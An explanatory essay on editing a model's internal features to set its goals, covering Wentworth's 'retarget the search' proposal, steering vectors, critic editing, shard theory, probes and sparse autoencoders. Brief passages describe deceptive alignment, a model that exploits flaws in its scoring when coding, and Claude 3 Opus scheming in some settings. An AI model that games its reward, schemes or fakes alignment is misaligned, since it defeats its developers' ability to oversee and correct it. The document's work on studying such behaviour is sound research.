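# Editing a model's internal features to change what drives its decisions

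## The proposal and the background it needs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on some task. Developers choose the task and the scoring rule, but they don't specify what the finished network should aim for. If it behaves as though it had a goal, that goal is whatever training produced. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, suggests a more direct way to give a network a goal. Researchers might find the part of the network that represents a goal they have chosen, find the parts that turn goals into action, and connect the two. The question is whether the network would then act on that goal.

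The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) named the idea "Just Retarget the Search" and presented its best-known version in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. His post is short, but it uses many terms from interpretability and reinforcement learning without explaining them.

### Inside a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers. The numbers a transformer computes along the way are its activations, which change with every input, while its weights stay the same. If a model processes "The soup was cold" and then "The soup was delicious", the activations at the last word differ, and anything the model has computed about the difference between the two soups is in those activations.

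Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this architecture in a way that much later work adopted. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. In the notation of *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), slightly simplified:

r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

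Here r(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ. Attn(ℓ) is the output of the layer's attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP(ℓ) is the output of a second component that works on one position at a time. Layers only add to the stream, so an early layer's contribution stays available to much later layers unless some layer cancels it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. All communication between layers passes through the stream, so it is a natural place to edit.

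A feature is a pattern of activations that stands for something, such as "this review is positive" or, in a network that plays a maze game, "cheese is here". The simplest way to model a feature is as a direction, which is a vector v in the space of possible activations. The more strongly the property holds, the further the activations a extend along v, as measured by the dot product v·a. Researchers find directions by training simple classifiers on activations, contrasting pairs of prompts, or learning large dictionaries of features. Usage of the word "feature" varies, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists work in which it means a single neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary or a node in a circuit.

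*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates a strong claim, that networks represent all features as directions, from a weak claim, that they represent some features this way. Work on the sentiment of film reviews, for instance, supports the weak claim, but some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which contradicts the strong one. The survey adds that evidence about how one feature is represented does not show how another is. Anyone who wants to edit a goal concept, meaning the model's representation of what its developers want it to pursue, therefore has to check what form that particular representation takes.

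A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Elhage and colleagues found a clear example in very small transformers with only attention layers. Suppose a text mentions "Marta Quill" and, a page later, "Marta" again. At "Quill", a head in the first layer adds a record to the stream that the previous token was "Marta". At the second "Marta", a head in the next layer matches that record and copies "Quill" forward, raising its probability as the next token. Elhage and colleagues called this second head an induction head. It depends on the first head, and such heads developed only in models with at least two attention layers.

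### Rewards, policies and the two alignment problems

The vocabulary of goals comes mostly from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which an agent acts, receives scores, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each situation, for example "at this junction, go left with probability 0.7". A language model's policy gives the probability of each possible next token after the text so far. Reward is the score itself, say 1 for reaching a door and 0 for anything else. A value function estimates the reward still to come from a situation s:

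V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the next move, r₁ is the reward for the one after it, and so on. E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, an agent that will reach the door on its third move is in a situation worth 0.81. After one move, its situation is worth 0.9.

Reward influences a network only by shaping its weights during training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, pointed out that a trained network's outputs depend on what the network computes, and no longer on the objective that selected it. The paper's example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and red objects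 that are not doors, the agent might go to a door or, just as competently, to a red object.

Hubinger and colleagues considered networks that contain their own optimiser, a process that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an internal objective. They split alignment for such networks into two problems. Outer alignment is the problem of matching the training objective to what the developers want, and inner alignment is the problem of matching the network's internal objective to the training objective. The red-door agent is a failure of inner alignment, because the reward was right for the task but the agent learned something else that fitted the reward. Hubinger and colleagues also offered biological evolution as a loose analogy. Evolution selects for the spread of genes, yet it produced humans, who plan for other things and sometimes decide not to have children.

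### Steering

The basic tool for editing a network while it runs is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv

The symbol h stands for the activations at some layer, usually the residual stream at one token position. The steering vector v is a direction associated with the property the researcher wants to increase. The coefficient α sets how far to push the activations along v, and a negative α pushes them the opposite way. The later layers receive the edited activations h′ instead of h and run as usual. The weights don't change, so the model returns to its original behavior when the researcher stops adding the vector.

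Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed v from as little as one pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", recorded the activations at the same layer, and subtracted the second from the first. Then they added a multiple of the difference while the model continued the sentence "I hate you because". This changed the continuation from an insult to a declaration of love. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL (a 2019 model with a 1,600-dimensional stream) raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

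More recent work builds the vector from more data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario had two versions, identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and took the vector's direction from it. They then set the length of v to the distance between the two sets' averages along that direction, so α = 1 moves the activations by the typical gap between honest and dishonest answers.

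The formula specifies what goes into the later layers, but not what comes out. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a given vector's effect depends on the activations it is added to and on the computation that follows. Examples like the wedding vector also show only that the model talks about weddings. Nobody has shown that it plans for them, or that it would find another way to bring one about if the usual way were blocked. Wentworth's proposal is about the harder task of changing what the model plans for.

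### "Just Retarget the Search"

Wentworth was reacting to a habit among alignment researchers. They would describe an elaborate training scheme and add that it would work much better with good interpretability tools. With tools that good, he argued, one could skip the scheme and align the model directly, in three steps:

1. Identify the model's internal concept for the alignment target, which might be human values, what the user intends, or corrigibility (roughly, a disposition to accept correction).
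2. Identify the retargetable search process inside the model.
3. Set the target of that search to the concept from step 1, by rewiring the connection or by setting the search's input.

A retargetable search takes any goal from a wide class and returns a plan for achieving it. Route-planning software is a familiar example. The same program finds the way to Seattle or to Sacramento, depending on which destination the user enters. Such a search usually breaks a problem into smaller ones and runs again on each, so planning a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle may include a search for the way to Sacramento. In the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth explained that the edit should set only the outermost goal and let the search generate its own subgoals.

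The proposal assumes that training produces such a search, which other researchers dispute. It also assumes a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different kinds of mind come to use roughly the same concepts if they learn from the same world. If the hypothesis is right, a network trained on human text and images should contain something close to the human concept that the developers want to point to.

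Wentworth's standard illustration of a natural abstraction is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their positions and speeds so quickly that soon only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume help to predict anything. Wentworth (2025) writes in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that this is a fact about the gas, and that it holds whether the observer is a human, an alien or a superintelligence. Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) turned part of the intuition into theorems in *Natural Latents*. They studied variables that account for all the dependence between parts of a system and that an observer can recover from each part separately. When a concept meets both conditions, two agents that predict the same things can in principle translate it between them.

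That is a good argument about gases, but the proposal depends on it holding for targets like "what the user intends", where the case is much weaker. One reader of the 2025 update objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds are built, in which case an AI would have no natural counterpart to them. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) makes the milder point that the relevant concepts could exist in the network but still be too fuzzy to target. Wentworth guessed that user intention would be easier to express in a model's internal language than human values.

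### What the proposal solves and what it leaves open

The main argument for the proposal is that it eliminates the inner alignment problem. Developers set the internal objective by hand, so it no longer matters which objective training would have produced. This follows almost by definition if both assumptions hold, the tools are good enough for all three steps, and the search actually governs the model's behavior. Wentworth valued the idea mainly because it reduces alignment to a smaller problem. He complained that other schemes tend to move the hard part of alignment from one black box to another, whereas this one removes a hard part and makes clear what remains.

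The proposal leaves several problems unsolved, and the post lists most of them. Someone still has to choose the target, which is the outer alignment problem. Developers would probably have to build the target from several of the model's concepts, since no single concept is likely to match it. They would also have to repeat the edit throughout training, starting while the search is only partly formed, or risk creating a capable model with the wrong goal before they edit it. Wentworth did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

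How much error is tolerable depends on its kind. Wentworth (2023), in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, observed that a target can be approximate and still safe, as long as it is approximate everywhere. Let U(x) be how good outcome x really is and u(x) the score that the model's target gives it, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε. The model picks the outcome x̂ that maximises u, while the truly best outcome is x*. Then

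U(x̂) ≥ u(x̂) − ε ≥ u(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε

and the loss is at most 2ε. The trouble starts when the error is small in familiar situations and large in others, because a strong search may well find the others. Wentworth's example is a Soviet nail factory whose planners judge it by the number of nails and which duly turns out masses of useless thumbtacks. A direction that researchers have fitted to a few dozen or a few thousand examples comes with no bound that holds everywhere.

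The model's concepts may also change as it learns. A physicist who once thought of heat as a fluid and now thinks of it as molecular motion uses the same word to refer to something different. If developers have tied a model's search to a concept that is later replaced in this way, the target may, in Wentworth's phrase, "fall apart". Wentworth and Lorell's theorems give conditions under which a concept survives a change of theory, but nobody has shown that the concepts developers want to use as goals meet those conditions.

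In the same discussion, Rohin Shah of DeepMind made the practical objection that the proposal makes no use of partial success. In a scheme such as debate, where two models argue before a judge, even a crude tool that shows a few neurons firing could help expose a lie. Retargeting needs the right concept and the right search, so a tool that finds neither doesn't help. Wentworth accepted this as one of the real points of disagreement. He defended his assumptions by arguing that if they fail, many rival schemes fail too, and that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous anyway. The second argument depends on the guess that dangerous capability requires such a search.

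Retargeting the search was still Wentworth's plan at the end of 2025, with natural abstraction as the main obstacle. He wrote in *The Plan − 2025 Update* that how a network represents the structure of its environment was still a wide-open question. In his view, researchers who declare that a network stores concepts in neurons or directions are guessing.

### Representing a goal and acting on it

A network can represent a goal without being driven by it. A chess program may compute its opponent's threats, and a language model writing a convincing poisoner must track what the poisoner wants. Humans can understand genetic fitness without caring about it. Hubinger and colleagues described a more worrying version, deceptive alignment, in which a network models the training objective accurately and scores well on it during training to serve a different goal. A researcher who looked inside such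 a network would find an accurate representation of the intended goal.

Interpretability has two operations that correspond to the two halves of this distinction. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) calls them measurement, which extracts a property from the activations, and intervention, which changes the activations along a direction. In the red-door agent, a classifier might read "door" from the activations without error in every maze, even while the agent walks past the blue door to a red object. Step 1 of Wentworth's proposal would have succeeded in that agent. To learn whether "door" influences where the agent goes, a researcher has to change the representation and watch what the agent does.

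## What could count as a motivation inside a network

Changing the "door" representation in the red-door agent would show whether it influences where the agent goes, but an edit can change an agent's course in several ways. It might change what the agent treats as worth reaching, change where the agent represents things as being, or directly affect its choice of move. Only the first changes a motivation. "Motivation" here means a part of the network that makes actions more or less likely according to how well they serve something it represents, and the term implies nothing about experience.

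### Beliefs, values and actions

Suppose an agent has to choose between two rooms. Coffee is in room A with probability 0.9 and otherwise in room B, and tea is in the other room. The agent values coffee at 1 and tea at 0.4, and it scores each room by the average value of what it will find there:

A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94

B: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46

So the agent goes to A. To send it to B instead, an editor could hold its probability for "coffee is in A" at 0.1, whatever it sees or hears. The editor could also raise the value it places on tea to 2, or leave its beliefs and values alone and force the output "go to B". All three edits work, and someone who sees only this one choice can't tell which was made.

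Now somebody swaps the drinks and tells the agent that coffee is in B with probability 0.9.

| Edit | Scores of A and B at first | Choice | Scores after the swap | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94, 0.46 | A | 0.46, 0.94 | B |
| Belief held at 0.1 | 0.46, 0.94 | B | 0.46, 0.94 | B |
| Tea worth 2 | 1.1, 1.9 | B | 1.9, 1.1 | A |
| Action forced | 0.94, 0.46 (no effect) | B | 0.46, 0.94 (no effect) | B |

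Only the agent with the edited value follows the tea to A. The agent with the fixed belief goes to B and usually finds coffee, as the unedited agent would. The agent with the forced action goes to B whatever is there.

Researchers can therefore test any claim to have edited a motivation by changing the circumstances and checking whether the agent changes its behaviour as the new goal requires. One change may not be enough. Suppose the editor had altered the belief once, without holding it in place, and the news was only that the drinks had changed places. The agent would revise its 0.1 to 0.9 and walk to A looking for coffee, and an observer would take it for a tea drinker. A machine in the corridor that always dispenses tea would distinguish this agent from one whose value had been edited. The agent with the edited value would choose the machine, scoring it at 2 against 1.9 for the better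 room, while the agent with the altered belief would score it at 0.4 and walk past.

Psychologists test animals in a similar way. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes experiments in which a rat learns where the water is in a maze and the experimenter then moves the water. Psychologists call the rat's behaviour a habit if it keeps going to the old place, but if it soon stops, they take that as evidence that the rat represents a goal.

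The 2 in the example is meaningful only relative to the value of coffee. If coffee is worth c and tea is worth t, room A beats room B by 0.8(c − t), so any value for tea above coffee's 1 would have sent the agent to B. Multiplying both values by ten would not change the choice. Abel and Ho make this point in general form, following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern: preferences fix a scale of values only up to a positive multiplier and an added constant. An editor therefore needs to know how strong the competing values are before deciding how far to raise a new one.

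Nobody has labelled the beliefs and values in a trained network, and behaviour alone often doesn't reveal them. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* (2026) argues that this is true of language models, because two models may act alike on almost every ordinary input while pursuing different objectives. The difference may matter only in rare cases. The paper recommends examining internal activations and using interventions for which rival explanations predict different behaviour. What someone editing a network should look for depends on how networks represent motivations.

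### A search process with a replaceable goal

In Wentworth's proposal, the motivation is the goal that a search process receives. An editor replaces that goal and leaves everything else unchanged, including the search itself and the network's representation of its surroundings. If this works, one edit should change behavior in many situations. For example, if the edit replaces coffee with tea as the goal, an agent that seeks coffee should instead plan to get tea, wherever the tea is. If the tea is in a locked room, the agent should look for the key, even though nobody edited anything related to keys.

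*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* bases its claim that such a search exists on an argument by Hubinger and colleagues that training tends to favour compact programs. A procedure for working out good actions can take up less of a network than a stored response to every situation. Researchers have since found planning inside networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban. The claim that the search accepts almost any goal is stronger, and the discussion under Wentworth's post was mainly about that claim.

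Rohin Shah had two reasons to doubt that a network would contain a retargetable search. The first was that this is a very specific hypothesis about how intelligence works, and the arguments for it seemed to him too weak to make it likely. The second was that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then most of the work lies in generating those plans. If all ten of the coffee agent's candidate plans are ways of getting coffee, changing its goal to tea only selects whichever of them is best for getting tea.

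Wentworth replied that Shah seemed to be picturing brute-force search, and pointed to A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A* repeatedly extends the route for which this sum is lowest:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of reaching place n, and h(n) is a heuristic, a quick estimate of the cost from n to the goal. With a good heuristic, the program can ignore most of the map. Shah thought this algorithm made the proposal even harder to carry out, because an editor would have to replace the heuristic as well as the goal, and he expected powerful heuristics to be closely fitted to one goal.

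Wentworth answered that a program can generate heuristics automatically by relaxing the problem, which means dropping some of its constraints and solving the easier version. In a maze without walls the shortest route is a straight line, so the straight-line distance can serve as the heuristic:

h(n) = √((x − x_goal)² + (y − y_goal)²)

The formula gives 5 from the corner (0, 0) to a goal at (3, 4) and 10 to a goal at (6, 8). The program doesn't need to relearn anything when the goal moves, because the goal's coordinates are inputs to the formula. Wentworth expected trained systems to contain general methods like this one, along with heuristics that depend on the environment but very little on the goal.

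Another commenter brought up the chess program Stockfish. Its search would work for other goals, but much of its strength comes from estimates of which positions lead to a win. If someone changed its goal to one based on its number of pawns, those estimates would be useless, and they would probably have to recompute its endgame tables (stored results for positions with few pieces left). Finding equally good heuristics for the new goal would probably take a separate learning process. The commenter thought that heuristics multiply the speed of a search, so a general search would be much slower than a specialised one.

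The maze and the chess program support opposite conclusions because straight-line distance takes the goal as an input, while Stockfish's estimates have winning built into them. A network trained on many different tasks is more likely to learn heuristics that take the goal as an input. One reply in the thread made roughly this point, that the general systems people worry about most wouldn't be as specialised as Stockfish. Another was that a retargeted system might pursue its new goal inefficiently but still well enough, provided it had few unedited rivals. The Stockfish objection also complicates the coffee test, because an edit could redirect an agent completely and still leave it bad at its new goal. Clumsy pursuit of tea therefore doesn't prove that the editor missed the motivation.

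Shah then described two designs. In one, the whole network is a single search with a permanent goal, and he saw no reason why training wouldn't fill it with shortcuts for that goal. In the other, the search is a subroutine, and a different part of the network chooses which problems to give it. Wentworth had roughly the second design in mind. Shah asked whether the editor would then replace the part that chooses problems with a fixed goal and, if the system stayed competent, why training hadn't already put "reward" there. Wentworth replied that the editor would fix only the outermost goal, and that training would favor a search that can take other goals because it also has to work on subproblems. Shah accepted that a trained network could be built this way and that his efficiency argument didn't clearly apply to it. He still expected real systems to be tuned to the domains they trained on,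 with search playing a smaller role.

They also disagreed about whether anybody could easily retarget an adult human, given full access to the brain. Shah doubted it. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human. As evidence he described a colleague who had taken on a series of odd jobs, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. This is good evidence that people can plan for goals that others give them, but weaker evidence that an editor could replace a person's motivations by changing the input to their planner, because the colleague presumably had his own reasons for accepting each job, and those didn't change. Wentworth himself thought that most people run on cached habits most of the time and make little use of the planner.

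### A learned value function

An agent might instead keep its motivations in the part that scores plans. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, worked this out for artificial general intelligence whose learning algorithms resemble the brain's. He expects such systems to use model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of the world and plans with it. One part of the agent produces thoughts, such as "go to room A and drink the coffee". Another part, often called the critic, gives each thought a value, and the agent acts on thoughts that score well. In a simple version, the value of a thought is a weighted average over the concepts in it:

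V(thought) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Here vᵢ is the value attached to concept i and wᵢ is how prominent that concept is in the thought.

Byrnes gives the example of a person who suddenly comes to love the moon. Once the concept "moon" has a high value, every thought that contains it scores better, so the person looks at the moon more, collects moon-themed cards and perhaps volunteers as an astronaut. Byrnes would similarly give the concept "human flourishing" a high value in an AI. After the agent learned the concept, developers would find the activations that represent it and give them a very high value. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* (2023) describes this edit as setting the weights that run from the concept's representation to the critic.

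This edit doesn't require locating a search. The new value should affect any plan in which the concept appears, including plans the agent has never considered, so the edited agent should pass the coffee test. Byrnes said he couldn't predict the results in more detail. The weighted average also has an obvious flaw, since "a villain blows up the moon" includes the moon concept, and by the formula alone a moon-lover should like the idea. Byrnes thinks a thought in which the moon is first present and then gone gets a negative value because the critic also responds to change over time, but he hadn't settled the details.

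If developers set all the agent's other values to zero, it might neglect to recharge its battery, because it would want to recharge only after working out each time how that served human flourishing. Byrnes suggested letting the old values fade gradually while the agent learns to value useful steps for their own sake. He granted that the agent might eventually pursue those steps at the expense of human flourishing.

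Abel and Ho give an example of how values for intermediate steps can backfire. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours also rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. If slowing down costs her nothing, the best way to collect these rewards is to slow down and speed up again, over and over. Work by Andrew Ng and colleagues in 1999 showed how to avoid this. Extra rewards are sure to leave the best behaviour unchanged if each has the form

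F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the old situation, s′ is the new one, and Φ scores progress. Falling back then costs what moving forward earned, apart from discounting. An editor who simply raises the value of a useful step has no such guarantee.

Byrnes also argued that the agent wouldn't deceive itself, for instance by coming to believe that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon. It would judge any plan to change its beliefs by its current values, which are about the real moon. A commenter replied that people make this mistake all the time, and that the same mechanism would protect a mistaken value just as well. Someone who actually values the sight of a white disc would think it worse to care about a distant rock instead. The commenter gave the example of people who say they value peace and harmony but in practice only avoid conflict, which makes the conflicts harder to settle. If an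 edit made a model value a close substitute for the intended concept, that value could last for the same reason.

Some goals also can't be expressed as scores for single moves. Suppose an agent passes two forks, and its developers accept left at both or right at both but not a mixture. The scores for turning left at the first and second forks are L₁ and L₂, and the scores for turning right are R₁ and R₂. Left-left has to beat left-right, so L₂ must be greater than R₂. Right-right has to beat right-left, so R₂ must be greater than L₂. No set of scores can meet both conditions. Abel and Ho recount that they and five colleagues proved in 2021 that rewards which depend only on the current situation can't express every division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable. In the fork example, the editor would need a representation, at the second fork, of which way the agent turned at the first.

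Byrnes thought in 2023 that the plan had little to do with language models trained only to predict text, but could become relevant if developers built reinforcement-learning agents out of them. Developers have since gone a long way in that direction. The models they release usually have no separate critic, though, so an editor would have to find whatever evaluations the model has learned among its ordinary activations. Editing what an AI wants was still one of Byrnes's two general plans for alignment at the end of 2025 (*My AGI safety research*, 2025).

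### Many context-triggered influences

A network might have no central goal and no general critic to edit. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), presents Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's theory that human values are many separate influences on decisions, which they call shards. In their example, a person tells a joke, a friend smiles, and the brain registers a reward. Learning then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, and over time this produces a "friendship shard" that affects decisions in similar situations. Turner, who also led the early steering experiments, later looked for similar influences in a network that solves mazes.

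The idea is easy to write as a sum. In context c, action a receives the score

S(a) = g₁(c)s₁(a) + g₂(c)s₂(a) + …

where gᵢ(c) is how active shard i is in that context and sᵢ(a) is how hard it pushes towards the action. Suppose a coffee shard is active in the mornings and adds 2 to the score of room A, while another shard, active all day, adds 1 to whichever room has people in it, here room B. If the difference between two scores sets the log-odds of the choice, the agent goes to A on about 73% of mornings. Removing the coffee shard cuts this to 27%. In the evening the coffee shard is silent anyway, and removing it changes nothing.

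An editor could strengthen or weaken a shard, change what activates it, or change what it pushes towards. Each edit should change behaviour only where the shard is active, and other shards may still outweigh it. A researcher would therefore have to run the coffee test in many contexts, since an agent might follow the tea between rooms in the morning but ignore it in the afternoon. *From personas to intentions* also distinguishes a model's drives from its priorities, which determine which drive it follows when two conflict. A model might be helpful up to the point where helping would cause harm. An editor who wanted to move that point would have to change how the drives to help and to avoid harm interact, but could leave the strength of each unchanged.

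*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) applies a similar picture to AI systems. Mallen and Shlegeris call any computation that influences actions a cognitive pattern. One of their examples, taken from Turner, is a rule that makes a robot grab trash when its trash detector fires near the centre of its view. They define a motivation as a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result, which can be as simple as a closing bracket after every opening one. They say this describes the system's inputs and outputs, and they make no claim about a matching mechanism inside. This is a problem for editing, because a description of a model's motivations could predict its behaviour well without corresponding to any component that can be changed.

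Some evidence suggests that motivations in language models depend on context. Mallen and Shlegeris mention a model trained by Anthropic researchers that exploits flaws in its scoring when it writes code but behaves well in ordinary conversation, and they note that Claude 3 Opus has schemed to protect animal welfare in some settings and its own harmlessness in others. They point out that the same results would appear if the model had both concerns everywhere and each situation engaged only one of them. An edit would help in these cases, because removing one concern and testing the model in both settings would show whether the two are separate.

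Mallen and Shlegeris also give a reason to expect fewer and broader motivations. When a model is given a new kind of training task, it may have no specific habit that fits but can perhaps already predict which actions would score well. Training then strengthens whatever general motivation leads it to take those actions, such as seeking reward. If this happens often enough, the general motivation replaces the narrower ones. The argument depends on variety in training. If developers use only a handful of scoring methods, the model could end up with a separate motivation for each.

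One network could combine all of this. Wentworth's subroutine design needs something to select which problems the search works on, and a collection of shards could do that. Fixing the outermost goal would then bypass the shards without removing them, and any shards that also acted directly on behaviour would continue to do so.

### Combining goals and combining behaviours

Developers will usually want a model to pursue several goals together. Abel and Ho give the example of someone who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury. That person still goes on practice runs but lengthens them gradually. The two goals combine into a new one, and the person behaves differently because they plan for the combined goal.

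The behaviours themselves don't combine so easily. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one, and takes the best route past both. In another situation it wants the big cheese and a small pink one, and takes a different route. Averaging the two routes might send the rat straight to the big cheese, past neither of the small ones. A rat that wanted all three cheeses would work out a new path that collects them all. In their notation, π*_A is the best behaviour for goal A, and ⊕ stands for combining:

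π*_A ⊕ π*_B ≠ π*_(A⊕B)

A numerical example with the two rooms in their original arrangement shows the same thing. Room A has coffee with probability 0.9 and tea with probability 0.1, room B has the reverse, and a new room C has each drink with probability 0.8. An agent that wants only coffee goes to A, and one that wants only tea goes to B, because 0.9 beats 0.8. Averaging their behaviour gives an agent that picks A or B with equal probability. But an agent that values each drink at 1 scores A and B at 1.0 and C at 1.6, so it goes to C, which neither of the other two would choose.

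Adding the two agents' scores would have found room C, because it scored a close second for both, but adding their final choices can't, because those leave out the second-best option. In longer tasks, even adding the scores may not work. The blue-cheese rat's score for its first step is based on ignoring the pink cheese afterwards, and the pink-cheese rat's score is based on ignoring the blue, so their sum isn't the score for collecting both. An agent with a planner has to receive the combined goal before it plans.

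The same reasoning applies when researchers steer a model with two vectors at once:

h′ = h + αv₁ + βv₂

If the researchers made each vector by contrasting two ways of acting, it may carry little more than the behaviour, and adding two such vectors may produce only a blend of the two behaviours. If the vectors represent goals, and the researchers add them before the layers that work out what to do, the model could in principle find a plan that serves both. To tell which is happening, the researchers could use a situation like Room C, where the best option for the two goals together is one that neither vector brings about alone, and check whether the model chooses it when they add both.

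## Finding the features that represent a goal

To run a test like the one with Room C, researchers first need vectors that represent the two goals. They mostly get these from differences of means, linear probes or sparse autoencoders. The first two methods start from texts labelled as having or lacking a concept, while sparse autoencoders start from unlabelled activations.

### Difference of means

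The researcher runs the model on texts with the concept and texts without it, records the activations at one layer and one token position (often the last), and subtracts one average from the other:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the mean activation with the concept and μ₀ is the mean without it. Suppose a model has only two-dimensional activations, and a researcher records them at the end of four answers:

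| Answer | Activation |
|---|---|
| Long, honest | (4, 5) |
| Short, honest | (2, 1) |
| Long, dishonest | (3, 4) |
| Short, dishonest | (1, 0) |

The activations for the honest answers average (3, 3) and those for the dishonest ones (2, 2), so v = (1, 1). The dot product v·a then gives each answer an honesty score. The long and short honest answers score 9 and 3, and the long and short dishonest answers score 7 and 1. At each length, the honest answer scores 2 more than the dishonest one. But the short honest answer scores less than the long dishonest one, because length also moves the activations along v, changing the score by 6.

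Now suppose the researcher has only the long honest answer and the short dishonest one. The difference is (4, 5) − (1, 0) = (3, 5), which is the honesty direction (1, 1) plus (2, 4), the difference between a long answer and a short one. Steering with this vector would mostly push the model towards longer answers. This is the method's typical failure, because v contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts.

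The method also describes a concept with one straight line, which doesn't suit circular concepts like the days of the week. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) moved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B in a straight line from one day to another. The path cut across the circle, and the model's predictions jumped between days that aren't neighbours. If a goal concept has a shape like this, a difference of means gives only a straight path between two points on it.

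### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the labelled activations. Most are logistic regressions, which estimate the probability p that the concept is present:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is near 1 for texts with the concept and near 0 for the others. The result is a direction w and a score w·a for any new text. Unlike a difference of means, a probe takes into account how the activations vary within each set. In the example, w = (2, −1) gives both honest answers a score of 3 and both dishonest answers a score of 2, whatever their length. The Fisher discriminant makes the same kind of correction in one formula:

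w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ is the covariance of the activations within the sets, and its inverse reduces the weight of directions in which they vary a lot.

Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a probe below 0.5 tends to rank texts backwards. In the example, the probe's AUROC is 1. The difference of means ranks three of the four pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75.

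The probe's second weight is negative because it cancels out length, even though the honest answers have a higher second coordinate on average. Adding (2, −1) to the activations would therefore move the second coordinate the wrong way. This helps explain why Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the direction that best detects a concept isn't the one that best steers towards it.

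A probe will use anything that predicts the labels. If the activations have more dimensions than there are examples, which is common, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones. A high score on the training examples is therefore almost no evidence that the probe has found features that represent the goal.

### Sparse autoencoders

Differences of means and probes find only what somebody has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large dictionary of features, without any labels:

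z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

The list z holds the strength of every feature, and the function σ sets most of these strengths to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and â is the reconstruction of the original activation a. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + αR(z)

where R(z) is a penalty for using too many features and α sets its weight. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and simply keeps the k strongest features. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 8,192 features for a model with a 512-dimensional stream and let 64, 128 or 256 of them be active at a time.

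For the four answers above, a good dictionary would have an honesty feature (1, 1), a length feature (1, 2) and the constant b_dec = (1, 0). It would rewrite the long honest answer as

(4, 5) = (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, 2)

After training, a person or a language model reads the texts that strongly activate each feature and writes a label for it. Someone who wants an honesty feature searches the labels and takes the matching column of W_dec. The usual problem is that the label sounds right but the feature responds to something narrower or is an artifact of that training run.

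### Controls

A few controls can rule out specific ways in which a probe might score well without representing the concept.

Testing a probe on topics excluded from its training checks whether it depends on subject matter. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which tasks a model prefers. They sorted the tasks into 14 topics and tested each topic with a probe trained only on the others. The correlation between predicted and measured preferences was slightly lower on these held-out topics than on ordinary test tasks, falling from 0.87 to 0.83 in Gemma-3-27B and from 0.94 to 0.87 in Qwen-3.5-122B. The probes had therefore learned more than which topics the models liked. However, this test can't rule out reliance on a misleading cue that is present in every topic.

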